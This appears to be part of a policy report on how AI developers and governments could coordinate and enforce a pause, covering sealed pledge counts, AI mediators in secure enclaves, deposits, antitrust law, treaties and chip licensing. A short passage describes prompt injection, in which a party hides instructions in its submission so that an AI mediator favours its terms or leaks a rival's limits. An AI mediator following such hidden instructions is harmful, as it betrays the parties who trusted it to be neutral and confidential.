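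Each of those three live systems also operated within one country, where contracts and courts could discourage collusion. The Boston designers rejected an existing survey platform partly because its servers were abroad. They worried that employers wouldn't know what remedy they had if the operators colluded. The United States and China would face a much harder version of this problem because they share no court that could punish the trustees.

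The incentive to lie is also different. A farmer who pretended to want more contracts might have had to buy them. A developer that falsely promises to pause might get its rivals to stop while it continues, so lying can be its most profitable choice unless breaking the pledge carries a penalty.

Callisto has dealt with dishonest users, but its task ends once the lawyer has put survivors in touch with each other and explained their options. Most of the other systems are done once they publish a result. A successful pledge count would only start a pause, which the developers would then have to maintain.

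Developers could gather better evidence by starting with a smaller promise. For example, they could use a sealed count to decide whether to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have already discussed such access in public. The evaluators would know whether they got it, and a broken promise would do much less damage than a secret training run. The trial would show whether the companies' lawyers and boards would accept the system, and whether the companies kept a promise made through it.

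## Richer deals through AI mediators and secure hardware

A sealed count can only show whether enough developers accept a text whose wording they have already settled, and they may never settle it. Developer A might want an exemption for safety research, and B might want one for a training run already under way. C might accept three months while D insists on a year. They might also disagree about which experiments count as frontier training.

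Some conditions depend on facts that rivals keep secret. Amodei's limit on an American slowdown, for example, depends on America's lead over China, which no outsider can measure exactly. A developer might be willing to pause if no rival were far ahead of it, but it can't find that out from a count of yeses and noes.

### Promises that read each other

Suppose two developers, A and B, have payoffs like those in the earlier example. Each gets 3 if both pause and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets −2. An unconditional promise doesn't help, because if A promises to pause whatever happens, B gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional promise can be enough.

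Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave such promises an exact form. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses a move. Suppose both developers submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, race.*

The two texts match, so both developers pause and get 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A races, and B gets at most 0. Neither developer can gain by switching programs, so this is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always race are also an equilibrium, so the developers could still end up racing.

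Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this example, that minimum is 0, so the developers could sustain a lopsided deal in which B always pauses and A tosses a coin to decide whether to race. A would get 3.5 on average and B 0.5, and B still couldn't do better with a different program. The theory doesn't determine which of the many sustainable deals the parties should choose.

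Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since one stray comma would make both developers race. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, not to how it is written. It pauses outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two such programs run nested simulations of each other until a simulated copy pauses outright, after about 20 levels on average. Each level above then copies that pause. A rival that always races can exploit the program only 5% of the time, for an average gain of 0.2.

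Flexible promises can contradict each other. In an example from *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, one player commits to copying the other's move while the other commits to doing the opposite, so no pair of moves keeps both promises. Two developers that each insisted on staying a month ahead of the other would have the same problem. The counting rule for pledges avoids this problem because its conditions only set minimums.

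*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games where programs read each other's code. But a company isn't run by a program that its rivals can inspect. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical even for AI agents.

### Delegating to a mediator

A trusted mediator can replace the exchange of programs. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies games in which each player may let a mediator act on its behalf, and everyone knows the rule the mediator will follow. For the two developers, the rule could be that the mediator pauses both if both delegate, and races on behalf of one that delegates alone.

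Delegating is then never worse than acting directly. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 0 otherwise. If B stays out and races, A gets 0 whether it delegates or races. Monderer and Tennenholtz found that, in a wide class of games, mediators make possible arrangements that no group of players could gain by leaving together. Five developers would need this kind of stability if two of them might plan to leave together.

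The mediator can't force anyone to delegate, but it must be able to act for those who do. In a pause, that would mean controlling the developers' training clusters. If the mediator only proposed terms, each developer would still have to carry them out itself.

### Revealing a secret only on conditions

Both models assume that the players know the relevant facts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) drops this assumption and illustrates the difficulty with two countries on the verge of war.

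Suppose country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2 but doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which could be in either of two places. A sneak attack on the right place would gain country 1 one unit, and an attack on the wrong place would lose it two. Country 1 won't attack if it has to guess, because it would lose half a unit on average, but after an inspection it would be certain to gain one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight an avoidable war.

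A developer might be in a similar position if the only way to prove how far ahead it was would also reveal its methods.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional as well. Country 2 reveals its secrets only if country 1 has committed itself to an agreed settlement that rules out the sneak attack. They prove that with such commitments the players can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. The proof requires that nobody can disclose a false secret and that the players are highly transparent to one another. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the necessary degree of mutual transparency.

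They suggest that one way to build it is for AI agents to place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the agreed moves and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

### A language model in a sealed machine

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is the nearest existing thing to such a box. It is a part of a processor meant to run code that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A language model inside one could mediate between developers as follows:

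1. The developers agree on the model, its instructions and the program around it.
2. Before sending anything, each developer sends the enclave a fresh random number. The processor signs that number together with a hash of the code it has loaded, using a key built into the hardware. This signature, called an attestation, shows which code is running and that the certificate isn't an old one.
3. Each developer encrypts its real position so that only the enclave can read it. B might write that it would stop for six months if A did, provided it could finish its current run.
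4. The model searches for terms that everyone could accept.
5. The program releases either a proposed deal or the words "no deal", then deletes the positions.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the economics of a similar design for selling inventions. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, and a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In the paper's model, an AI agent for each side bargains inside the enclave, and the buyer receives the idea only if both agents accept a price. If an invention is worth 1 with the buyer's investment and 0.4 to the inventor alone, the agents split the extra 0.6 equally, so the inventor gets 0.7. If the negotiation fails, the program releases no transcript, as described in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026).

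Real agents make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues give the buyer's agent a maximum budget and let the seller's agent reject poor offers. A developer could similarly limit the length of any pause its agent can accept.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argued more broadly that a capable model can serve as a trusted third party if it keeps no memory and strict rules govern what goes in and out. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, then built a proof of concept. In one of its tasks, several parties submit private lists and learn only which categories the lists share. For example, three parties that submit lists of the drugs they prescribe might learn that they all prescribe anticoagulants and anti-inflammatories. Developers could use a similar method to look for exemptions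 they all want.

Duddu and He found that putting a model in an enclave wasn't enough to protect secrets, because the model could still repeat them in its answers. They trained the model to resist requests for secrets and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that reveals one. Leakage became negligible, and performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. But they tested the system on documents, lists and databases, not on negotiations between rivals over something each badly wanted.

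The research organisation Forethought outlines more ambitious tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of a series it introduced in February 2026. One is automated negotiation, in which each party's AI delegate talks to a neutral mediator that can hear private information without passing it on. Another is confidential monitoring, in which an AI auditor would examine one party's records, answer questions that both parties had agreed on, and then delete the data. Forethought writes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation "isn't possible today", and suggests starting with decisions such as the temperature of an office. It also warns that AI companies could use the same tools to collude against everyone else.

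ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* sets out how this publicly funded British research agency will support open-source tools and basic research for secure coordination between AI agents, along with a public contest with multi-million-pound prizes.

### Testing who is ahead

Developers can compare their positions in the race with the secure comparison described earlier, without a language model. It solves a problem posed by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their wealth.

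Suppose the five developers enter secret scores of 100, 96, 93, 88 and 70 on an agreed measure of progress. Each then learns only whether any rival is more than 10% ahead of it. The first three learn that no rival is that far ahead. The other two learn that at least one is, but not which one or by how much. For the developer with 88, this means a rival scored above 96.8. The same kind of calculation could activate a pledge, such as "we will pause if no rival is more than 10% ahead of us".

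The answer may calm a race if developers have been overestimating each other, but a developer that learns it is behind may work faster. As with repeated pledge counts, each further test would reveal more, so the parties should fix one margin in advance.

The hard part is getting honest scores. A party in the lead that wanted its rivals to pause could enter a falsely low score, and the protocol would compare it like any other. The parties could require an outside evaluator's signature on each score, but a developer could still keep its best model away from the evaluator.

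### What the hardware has to guarantee

In Duddu and He's design, the parties trust the chip maker and accept anything signed with its attestation keys. That is hard for a government to accept when the chip maker is based in a rival country. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the leading enclaves, are all American.

Physical security is a more immediate problem. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the latest enclave protections from all three companies. According to SecurityWeek, they could extract attestation keys and use them to run AI workloads without protection. With such a key, the operator of a sham mediator could present a valid certificate and read every developer's position.

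The manufacturers replied that their products were not designed to stop these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier statement to that effect unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. He is surely right in the case of a mediator, because the main reason to use an enclave is that nobody trusts the person who has the machine.

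AMD has sometimes gone further than its own definition required. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for a different attack that also needed physical access. Keeping the machine in a guarded room doesn't prevent every attack, however. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a flaw that let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD servers without physical access. AMD issued or scheduled fixes for that flaw too.

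Stephenson and colleagues would divide a secret among enclaves from different providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach has a chance p of detection and a caught provider loses C, the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect is worth

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) ÷ (1 − p)^k

Suppose that C is $1 billion and p is one half. One enclave can protect a secret worth $1 billion, while a scheme that takes three colluders can protect one worth $21 billion. If p is only 10%, the second figure falls to about $1.1 billion. (An earlier line of their derivation has a different inequality, under which extra enclaves would make the secret less safe, but the final formula fits their description.)

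The formula is more useful for inventions than for state secrets. It assumes that providers get caught independently of each other, and the penalty, like the trustees' deposits, wouldn't deter an intelligence service.

A simpler option for a single negotiation would be for two governments to buy a machine at random, keep it offline under joint guard for a day, and destroy it afterwards. The enclave would then be a second line of defence. This would be cumbersome, but no more so than many arms-control inspections.

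### Whether the mediator is fair

An attestation can prove that the agreed model is running, but not that the model is neutral. The most capable models come from the companies that would be negotiating, and OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to let Claude decide what it should accept from Anthropic. A weaker model from an outsider would be less suspect but might miss good deals. The parties could run several models and release only a proposal that all of them produced or approved, though models trained on similar data may share a bias.

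A developer could manipulate even a fair model by hiding an instruction in its submission to favour the developer's terms or to include a rival's minimum in the final proposal. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A yes-or-no count is immune because a 0 or a 1 leaves no room for instructions. The enclave offers no protection, because it would run the model correctly even if the model were following the hidden instruction.

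Parties can also lie about what they would accept. Suppose A would accept a pause of at most eight months, B would accept one of at least four, and the mediator picks the midpoint, six. A can shorten the pause to four and a half months by claiming a maximum of five. If B exaggerates too and demands at least six, the mediator finds no overlap and there is no pause, although both would have accepted anything from four to eight months. Forethought acknowledges that no design can entirely remove the incentive to lie without giving up many good deals.

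Cryptocurrency markets offer a warning, because they already use decentralised commitment devices, which are programs that a network of computers runs without central control. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) describe how the operators who decide the order of transactions profit from seeing them first. An operator who sees a large purchase coming can buy just before it and sell just after. They also warn that users may misreport their situation to a mediator and that a mediator may take bribes to accept false reports.

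These devices have withstood attacks by people with millions or billions of dollars at stake, a much harder test than any AI mediator has passed. But they mostly control digital assets, which a program can transfer by itself, and a program has no comparable power over a data centre.

### Choosing a referee

| | Sealed count by secure multi-party computation | Language model in an enclave | Human third party |
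|---|---|---|---|
| What it can handle | Numbers and fixed options | Free text, including exemptions and definitions | Free text and follow-up questions |
| Whom the parties must trust | Enough trustees not to collude | The chip maker, whoever holds the machine, and the model's developer | One person or office |
| How a party could cheat | False answers | False answers and hidden instructions | False answers, bribes and pressure |
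| What may survive a failure | Shares that trustees kept | Nothing, if the enclave held | Whatever the person remembers |
| Experience so far | Live uses since 2008, though none for a pause | Prototypes | Long use in diplomacy and business |

The parties could in principle run the language model under secure multi-party computation instead of in an enclave. Duddu and He report that such cryptographic methods take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 300 seconds per token, a 10,000-token answer would take about five weeks. Developers could perhaps wait that long for one answer, but not for a negotiation with several rounds.

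A human mediator can't forget what the parties said and can be pressured like any single referee. But a good mediator can ask B why it needs an exemption and notice when the answer doesn't make sense. The parties also know whom to blame for a leak. A human is probably the better choice for working out the wording of a first agreement, and an AI model could help without access to any party's real limits.

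The final choice can still be secret. Suppose the developers, with whatever help they like, draft 12 packages, covering every combination of three lengths of pause, two rules on safety research and two rules on runs already under way. Each developer then marks, for every package and every possible number of participants, whether it would join. Five developers would give 300 sealed answers, which is very few for secure computation. The trustees find the packages that work and pick one by a rule agreed beforehand, such as the largest group first and then the longest pause.

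A menu can't include a compromise that nobody thought of, and it leaves out private facts unless the parties add a test like the one for leads. But it covers most of the disagreements about length, exemptions and definitions without anyone having to trust a chip maker or a model. AI could also help with the cryptography. *Protocol Agent* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well agents recognise which cryptographic tool suits a situation, persuade the other side to use it, and run it correctly. An agent with these skills would help its owner use a sealed count, and rivals wouldn't have to trust it with their secrets.

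## Turning a result into an obligation

A successful count proves that D promised to pause, but D's computers keep running until somebody at D stops them. Someone with power over D has to ensure that D is penalized if it breaks the promise, or take the decision away from D.

A signature alone does not create an obligation. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories are public, but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

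### Contracts between developers

The developers could make each sealed pledge a legal offer that becomes a contract with the other signers if the count succeeds. If D then kept training, the others could sue.

- **Money.** Courts award damages for losses that the claimant can prove, and A would struggle to prove what D's extra six months of research had cost it. The contract could fix a sum in advance. But American courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and not if its purpose is to frighten the other side into complying.
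- **An order to stop.** A judge can forbid D to continue a training run and can punish executives who disobey. This is the only contractual remedy that would actually produce a pause, but the judge has discretion to refuse it, and the other developers would need evidence of the run first.

Chinese and American companies could use arbitration, since both countries belong to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce awards made abroad. But a court may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, and it might well refuse to halt a project that its government considered vital.

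A contract must also be signed by someone with authority to bind the company, so each pledge should come with a board resolution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom, although courts usually defer to their business judgement.

Listed companies have a further problem, because American securities rules generally give them four business days to disclose a material agreement outside their ordinary business, even if its obligations are still conditional. Anthropic, which went public in November, would probably have to announce a pause within a week of a successful count. This is one reason to treat a sealed pledge as an offer, since developers that signed a binding framework contract before the count might have to disclose that too.

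### How large a deposit would have to be

A deposit avoids the need to collect damages afterwards. Each developer hands over a sum D, and loses it if the others catch it breaking the pledge. If p is the chance of detection and G is what the developer would gain by cheating, the deposit deters cheating when

p × D > G

The sums are enormous for the leading developers. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. The Associated Press story "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" put it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the company's first day of trading in November. If a company of that size could add 5% to its value by secretly training through a six-month pause, it would gain $87.5 billion.

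| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if a cheat keeps its gain | Deposit needed if detection wipes out the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $97 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $175 billion | $88 billion |
| 10% | $875 billion | $788 billion |

The last column applies if the others catch the cheater early enough to stop the run and have the model destroyed. The deposit then needs to satisfy p × D > (1 − p) × G. Good monitoring helps because it makes detection more likely and lets the cheater keep less.

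For comparison, Anthropic's share offering, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion. At June's valuation, all the deposits in the table would be about 45% smaller, but most would still be out of reach. The gain from cheating may also be far more than 5%. If cheating added 20% to a company's value and had a 10% chance of being detected, the company would have to deposit twice its value.

Large deposits also burden honest developers. Suppose a developer's $175 billion in escrow earns four percentage points a year less than the developer pays for its capital. Keeping the money there for six months would cost the developer $3.5 billion. A 2% chance of wrongly losing the deposit would add another $3.5 billion in expected losses.

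A company could put up shares instead, by promising to issue new ones to a public fund if a panel found it in breach. With a 50% chance of detection, a stake of 10% would be enough to deter cheating for the $87.5 billion gain. The company wouldn't have to raise any cash, and the penalty would grow if cheating proved more profitable than expected. The forfeited shares or money shouldn't go to the other developers, because they could then profit from a false accusation. None of this would deter a developer that expected a decisive lead to make money irrelevant.

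### Putting the deposit in a smart contract

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could hold a deposit so that nobody has to trust an escrow agent with it. Liu and Green (2025), in *zk-agreements*, describe a version that keeps the terms of the agreement private:

1. The two parties sign a contract in machine-readable form. They record a hash of it on the blockchain and lock up the money.
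2. An independent evaluator collects data on what the parties did and sends it to a secure enclave.
3. The enclave compares the data with the terms and calculates a compliance ratio from 0 to 1.
4. The smart contract checks a zero-knowledge proof that the result belongs to the agreement on record, then divides the money according to the ratio.

If a developer had deposited $10 billion and scored 0.9, it would get back $9 billion. Liu and Green's own example, a tenant's security deposit, shows the method's limits. A program can't detect whether a tenant has damaged the flat or whether a developer has started a training run. It pays out based on whatever the evaluator reports, so the developers must trust an evaluator instead of an escrow agent. The design also depends on nobody physically tampering with the enclave.

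Nor is it completely private. The blockchain shows how much money the parties have locked up, and $10 billion would attract attention.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

All this assumes that a court would treat the contract as lawful. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some automatically, including plain agreements between rivals to limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

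It isn't clear that safety counts as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied, in effect, that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. Such an agreement is uncomfortably close to one about the pace of research.

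AI companies have already faced this. On 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed slowing down, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and they object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company choosing to do so on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). A developer that stops first is therefore in a much better legal position than one that waits for the others to sign.

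The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. That might seem to favour sealed pledges, which would give plaintiffs less to quote, but secrecy would make the companies' position worse in three ways:

- A successful count produces signed pledges. Plaintiffs in cartel cases usually have to infer an agreement from hints, and here they would have the document.
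- A failed count isn't safe either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that merely invites a rival to collude.
- Companies that expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If the trustees deleted their shares after a failed count, a judge might see destruction of evidence where the designers saw privacy. A court could also order each developer to hand over its own copy of its answer, along with the board minutes, without breaking any encryption.

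The developers could reduce the danger by keeping only the answers secret. They could publish the pledge's text, purpose and length, and inform the authorities before the count.

Fear of liability alone deters some cooperation. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. A pause would be much harder to approve than such contact, and an analysis in Lawfare describes it as the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form".

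### Proposals for a safe harbour

Amodei asked the government in September for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. The first official reaction came from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, who said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the bid as an attempt to protect their market position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some critics of the industry agree with the administration, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the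 Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Lawyers are more divided over guidance, a milder remedy in which the agencies would explain what they consider lawful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Almost all opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or a prompt business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The panel's opposition to an exemption is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby, but the published answers are too few to show what lawyers in general think.

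The agencies were already considering new guidance. In February 2026, they asked for comments on collaborations between competitors, and in response the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) requested safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. An earlier Lawfare piece proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

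But guidance and review letters just describe what the agencies intend to do. Only a statute can stop a private lawsuit like the one from September, in which a successful plaintiff can collect three times its damages.

One such statute, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is before Congress. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July. A summary from Schiff's office (2026) emphasizes Chinese attempts to copy American models, but the bill covers more than sharing information about them. It would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce listed security risks, which include losing the ability to control a system. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what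 they planned to restrict.

The bill would suit a sealed count fairly well, because the department would have to keep the notice from the public and the developers could file it after the count succeeded but before the pause began. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a failed count, so the developers would do better to file before the count.

Two provisions could cause trouble. The companies would have to prove that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose, which would be open to dispute if a pause also saved each of them billions in computing costs. The Attorney General could also block a pause by showing that it was likely to increase security risks overall. Those risks include threats from AI development by countries such as China, so an administration that thought a pause would help Chinese developers could use this provision to block it.

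### Competition law in Europe and China

European law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on economic matters forbids agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". It makes them automatically void, so no developer could enforce one. The European Commission can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021, it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

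An agreement can be exempt from the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition. Developers could argue that a short pause produces safer models, but they would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The Commission's 2023 guidelines offer a limited safe harbour for joint environmental and social standards, but nothing similar for a pause in AI development.

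China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology, with exceptions for some public purposes.

A legal duty to slow down avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law haven't agreed on anything with each other. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. A legislature could also make such a law conditional. Connecticut did this in 2013 with a law on labelling genetically modified food. The law was to take effect only after four other states, including a neighbour, had passed similar laws and the participating north-eastern states together had more than 20 million people. Too few states followed, and Congress overrode state labelling laws in 2016.

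### Treaties that wait for others

Governments have long experience with conditional promises of this kind. Three agreements show how much depends on the choice of threshold.

| Agreement | Takes effect when | Status | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | At least 55 parties with at least 55% of emissions have joined | In force since 4 November 2016 | China, the United States and Russia together |
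| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states have ratified | Not in force; nine of the 44 are missing | Any one of the 44 |
| US National Popular Vote compact (2006) | Member states have at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes | Not in force; members had 209 votes when Maine joined in April 2024 | States with 269 votes or more |

Members of the compact promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide.

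The Paris Agreement met its double threshold within a year. In the figures used for the threshold, China had about 20% of emissions, the United States 18% and Russia 7.5%, so any two of them could have stayed out without preventing the agreement from taking effect. But the agreement required little of its members. Each country chose its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement's quick entry into force is therefore weak evidence that a double threshold would bring a demanding AI pause into force.

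The test-ban treaty shows the risk of naming too many essential parties. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed. The list of essential parties was long because it included states with nuclear reactors as well as those with nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that named every country with a large data centre would also risk never entering into force.

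Most treaties also have to meet their threshold only once. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally stays in force even if so many parties leave that it no longer meets its original condition. A developer that pledged to pause "if at least four do" would want to be released from the pledge if only two were left. The popular vote compact handles this better, because it governs a presidential election only if its members have a majority of electoral votes on 20 July of that year.

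### Whether a state can bind itself in secret

All three agreements use a public count of their members. A sealed version would conflict with the rules on ratifying and registering treaties. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and in China the standing committee of the national legislature must approve important ones. The United Nations Charter requires members to register treaties so that the UN can publish them. An unregistered treaty can still be valid, but the parties can't rely on it before the International Court of Justice or any other UN body.

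An American president can make some international agreements without the Senate's approval. The executive has to report these to Congress, but it can send classified ones to the relevant committees in confidence. Secret promises between leaders can also work without a court to enforce them. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey, and his brother refused to put the promise in writing. The missiles were gone by the following spring. The Soviet Union could see whether the missiles had left, but it is much harder to check a promise about a training run.

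Secrecy is also impractical when private companies have to pause, because a government can't easily punish a company for breaking an unpublished rule. So a state can seal its offer, but it must make the obligation public soon after a successful count.

The two governments could separate these steps. They would hold the count in secret, and a successful count would oblige them only to publish the agreement and seek approval at home. The legislature may then refuse. President Clinton signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down three years later. To prevent this, Congress could pass a law in advance that authorised the president to join a pause if China did too. This would show that Congress was willing without revealing whether the president had pledged.

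### Getting out again

A pledge does little to bind a party that can leave whenever it likes, but few will sign one they can never leave. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, and changes of government then led it to leave in November 2020, rejoin in February 2021 and leave again in January 2026. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, but a president can't repeal a statute alone. A pause would therefore last longer if Congress also wrote it into domestic law.

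Companies also change their minds. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and within a week he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. A contract still binds the company after such changes, but new management may decide that breaking it is cheaper than complying. The contract should also cover subsidiaries and buyers, or a developer could sell its training project to a company that never signed.

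The notice period matters more than the formal right to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in December 2001. If a six-month pause had the same rule, nobody could leave before it ended. In a pause of several years, six months' notice would give the other parties time to prepare if the departing party obeyed the limits until the notice expired.

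Under the popular vote compact, a state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term stays bound until the next president has qualified for office, so a state that dislikes the likely winner can't back out. A pause agreement could similarly prevent a party from leaving while a panel is investigating it.

A fixed term makes an agreement easier to sign but creates a deadline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension of five years and expired in February 2026. As an AI pause neared its end, each developer would have reason to stockpile chips and prepare a large training run to start as soon as the pause expired. The gradual increases that Finke proposes would reduce this incentive.

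### Chips that enforce the limit

Contracts and treaties provide for penalties after a breach, but AI chips could be designed to prevent one. Under one family of proposals, each chip would contain a secure component that let it run at full speed only with a valid licence. The licence would allow a fixed amount of computing and then expire. If a count produced a compute cap, the holders of the signing keys would issue only licences that kept computing within the cap.

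*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have its members develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips. These mechanisms would give finer control, which would allow more safe uses of AI with fewer inspections. Until they existed, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

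A licence for each chip isn't enough. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 12 days, and 1,000 such chips working together would reach the limit of 10²⁴ in the same time. The licences would also have to restrict how many chips could work on the same run.

The hardest question is who would hold the keys. If Nvidia or the US government held them, China would have to trust a switch in its data centres that Americans controlled. China is already suspicious. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of the company's chips. Nvidia denied that it had built any.

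The two countries could divide the signing key equally, but if each appoints two of four keyholders and any action needs three signatures, either country can block an action by refusing to sign. If the chips need a licence to keep running, either country can use this veto to shut down the other's data centres. If the chips run until they receive an order to stop, it can use the veto to protect its own defector. A neutral fifth keyholder would break the tie but would have enormous power over both economies.

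Hardware enforcement also has practical limits. Attackers with physical access have already defeated the secure enclaves of all three leading manufacturers, and a developer that wanted to break a pause would have its own engineers and months of unsupervised access to the chips. Limits on chips wouldn't stop research into more efficient algorithms either. Most chips already in data centres would lack the new component, so for several years a cap would also depend on somebody monitoring the older chips that couldn't enforce it.

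## Checking that a pause or compute cap is kept

Suppose the five developers have agreed to keep every training run below 10²⁵ operations. Developer D publishes a zero-knowledge proof that its latest run used 9 × 10²⁴, and the others verify it. D may still have broken the agreement, because the proof covers only the run that D chose to describe, and D could have done another run above the cap in a different building.

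Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation guarantee that a computer has processed its inputs correctly, but not that the inputs are true or complete. This limitation is the input problem. Counting pledges largely avoids it, because D's signed yes is itself the pledge. But a compliance report describes events outside the computer, so D can lie about them or leave some out.

It helps if whoever measures those events signs the measurements. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that depend on outside facts, such as the result of a physical experiment. In the paper's model, zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such computations, but they can if the outside source digitally signs each answer. With a power meter that signed its readings, D could prove that its data centre had used no more electricity than its declared work required,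 without publishing either figure. The other developers would have to trust the meter and make sure that no cable bypassed it.

Checking a compute cap involves three questions:

- Are the declared chips doing what their owner claims?
- Are there chips that nobody has declared?
- Does the cap still cover the systems that would be dangerous?

### Counting operations

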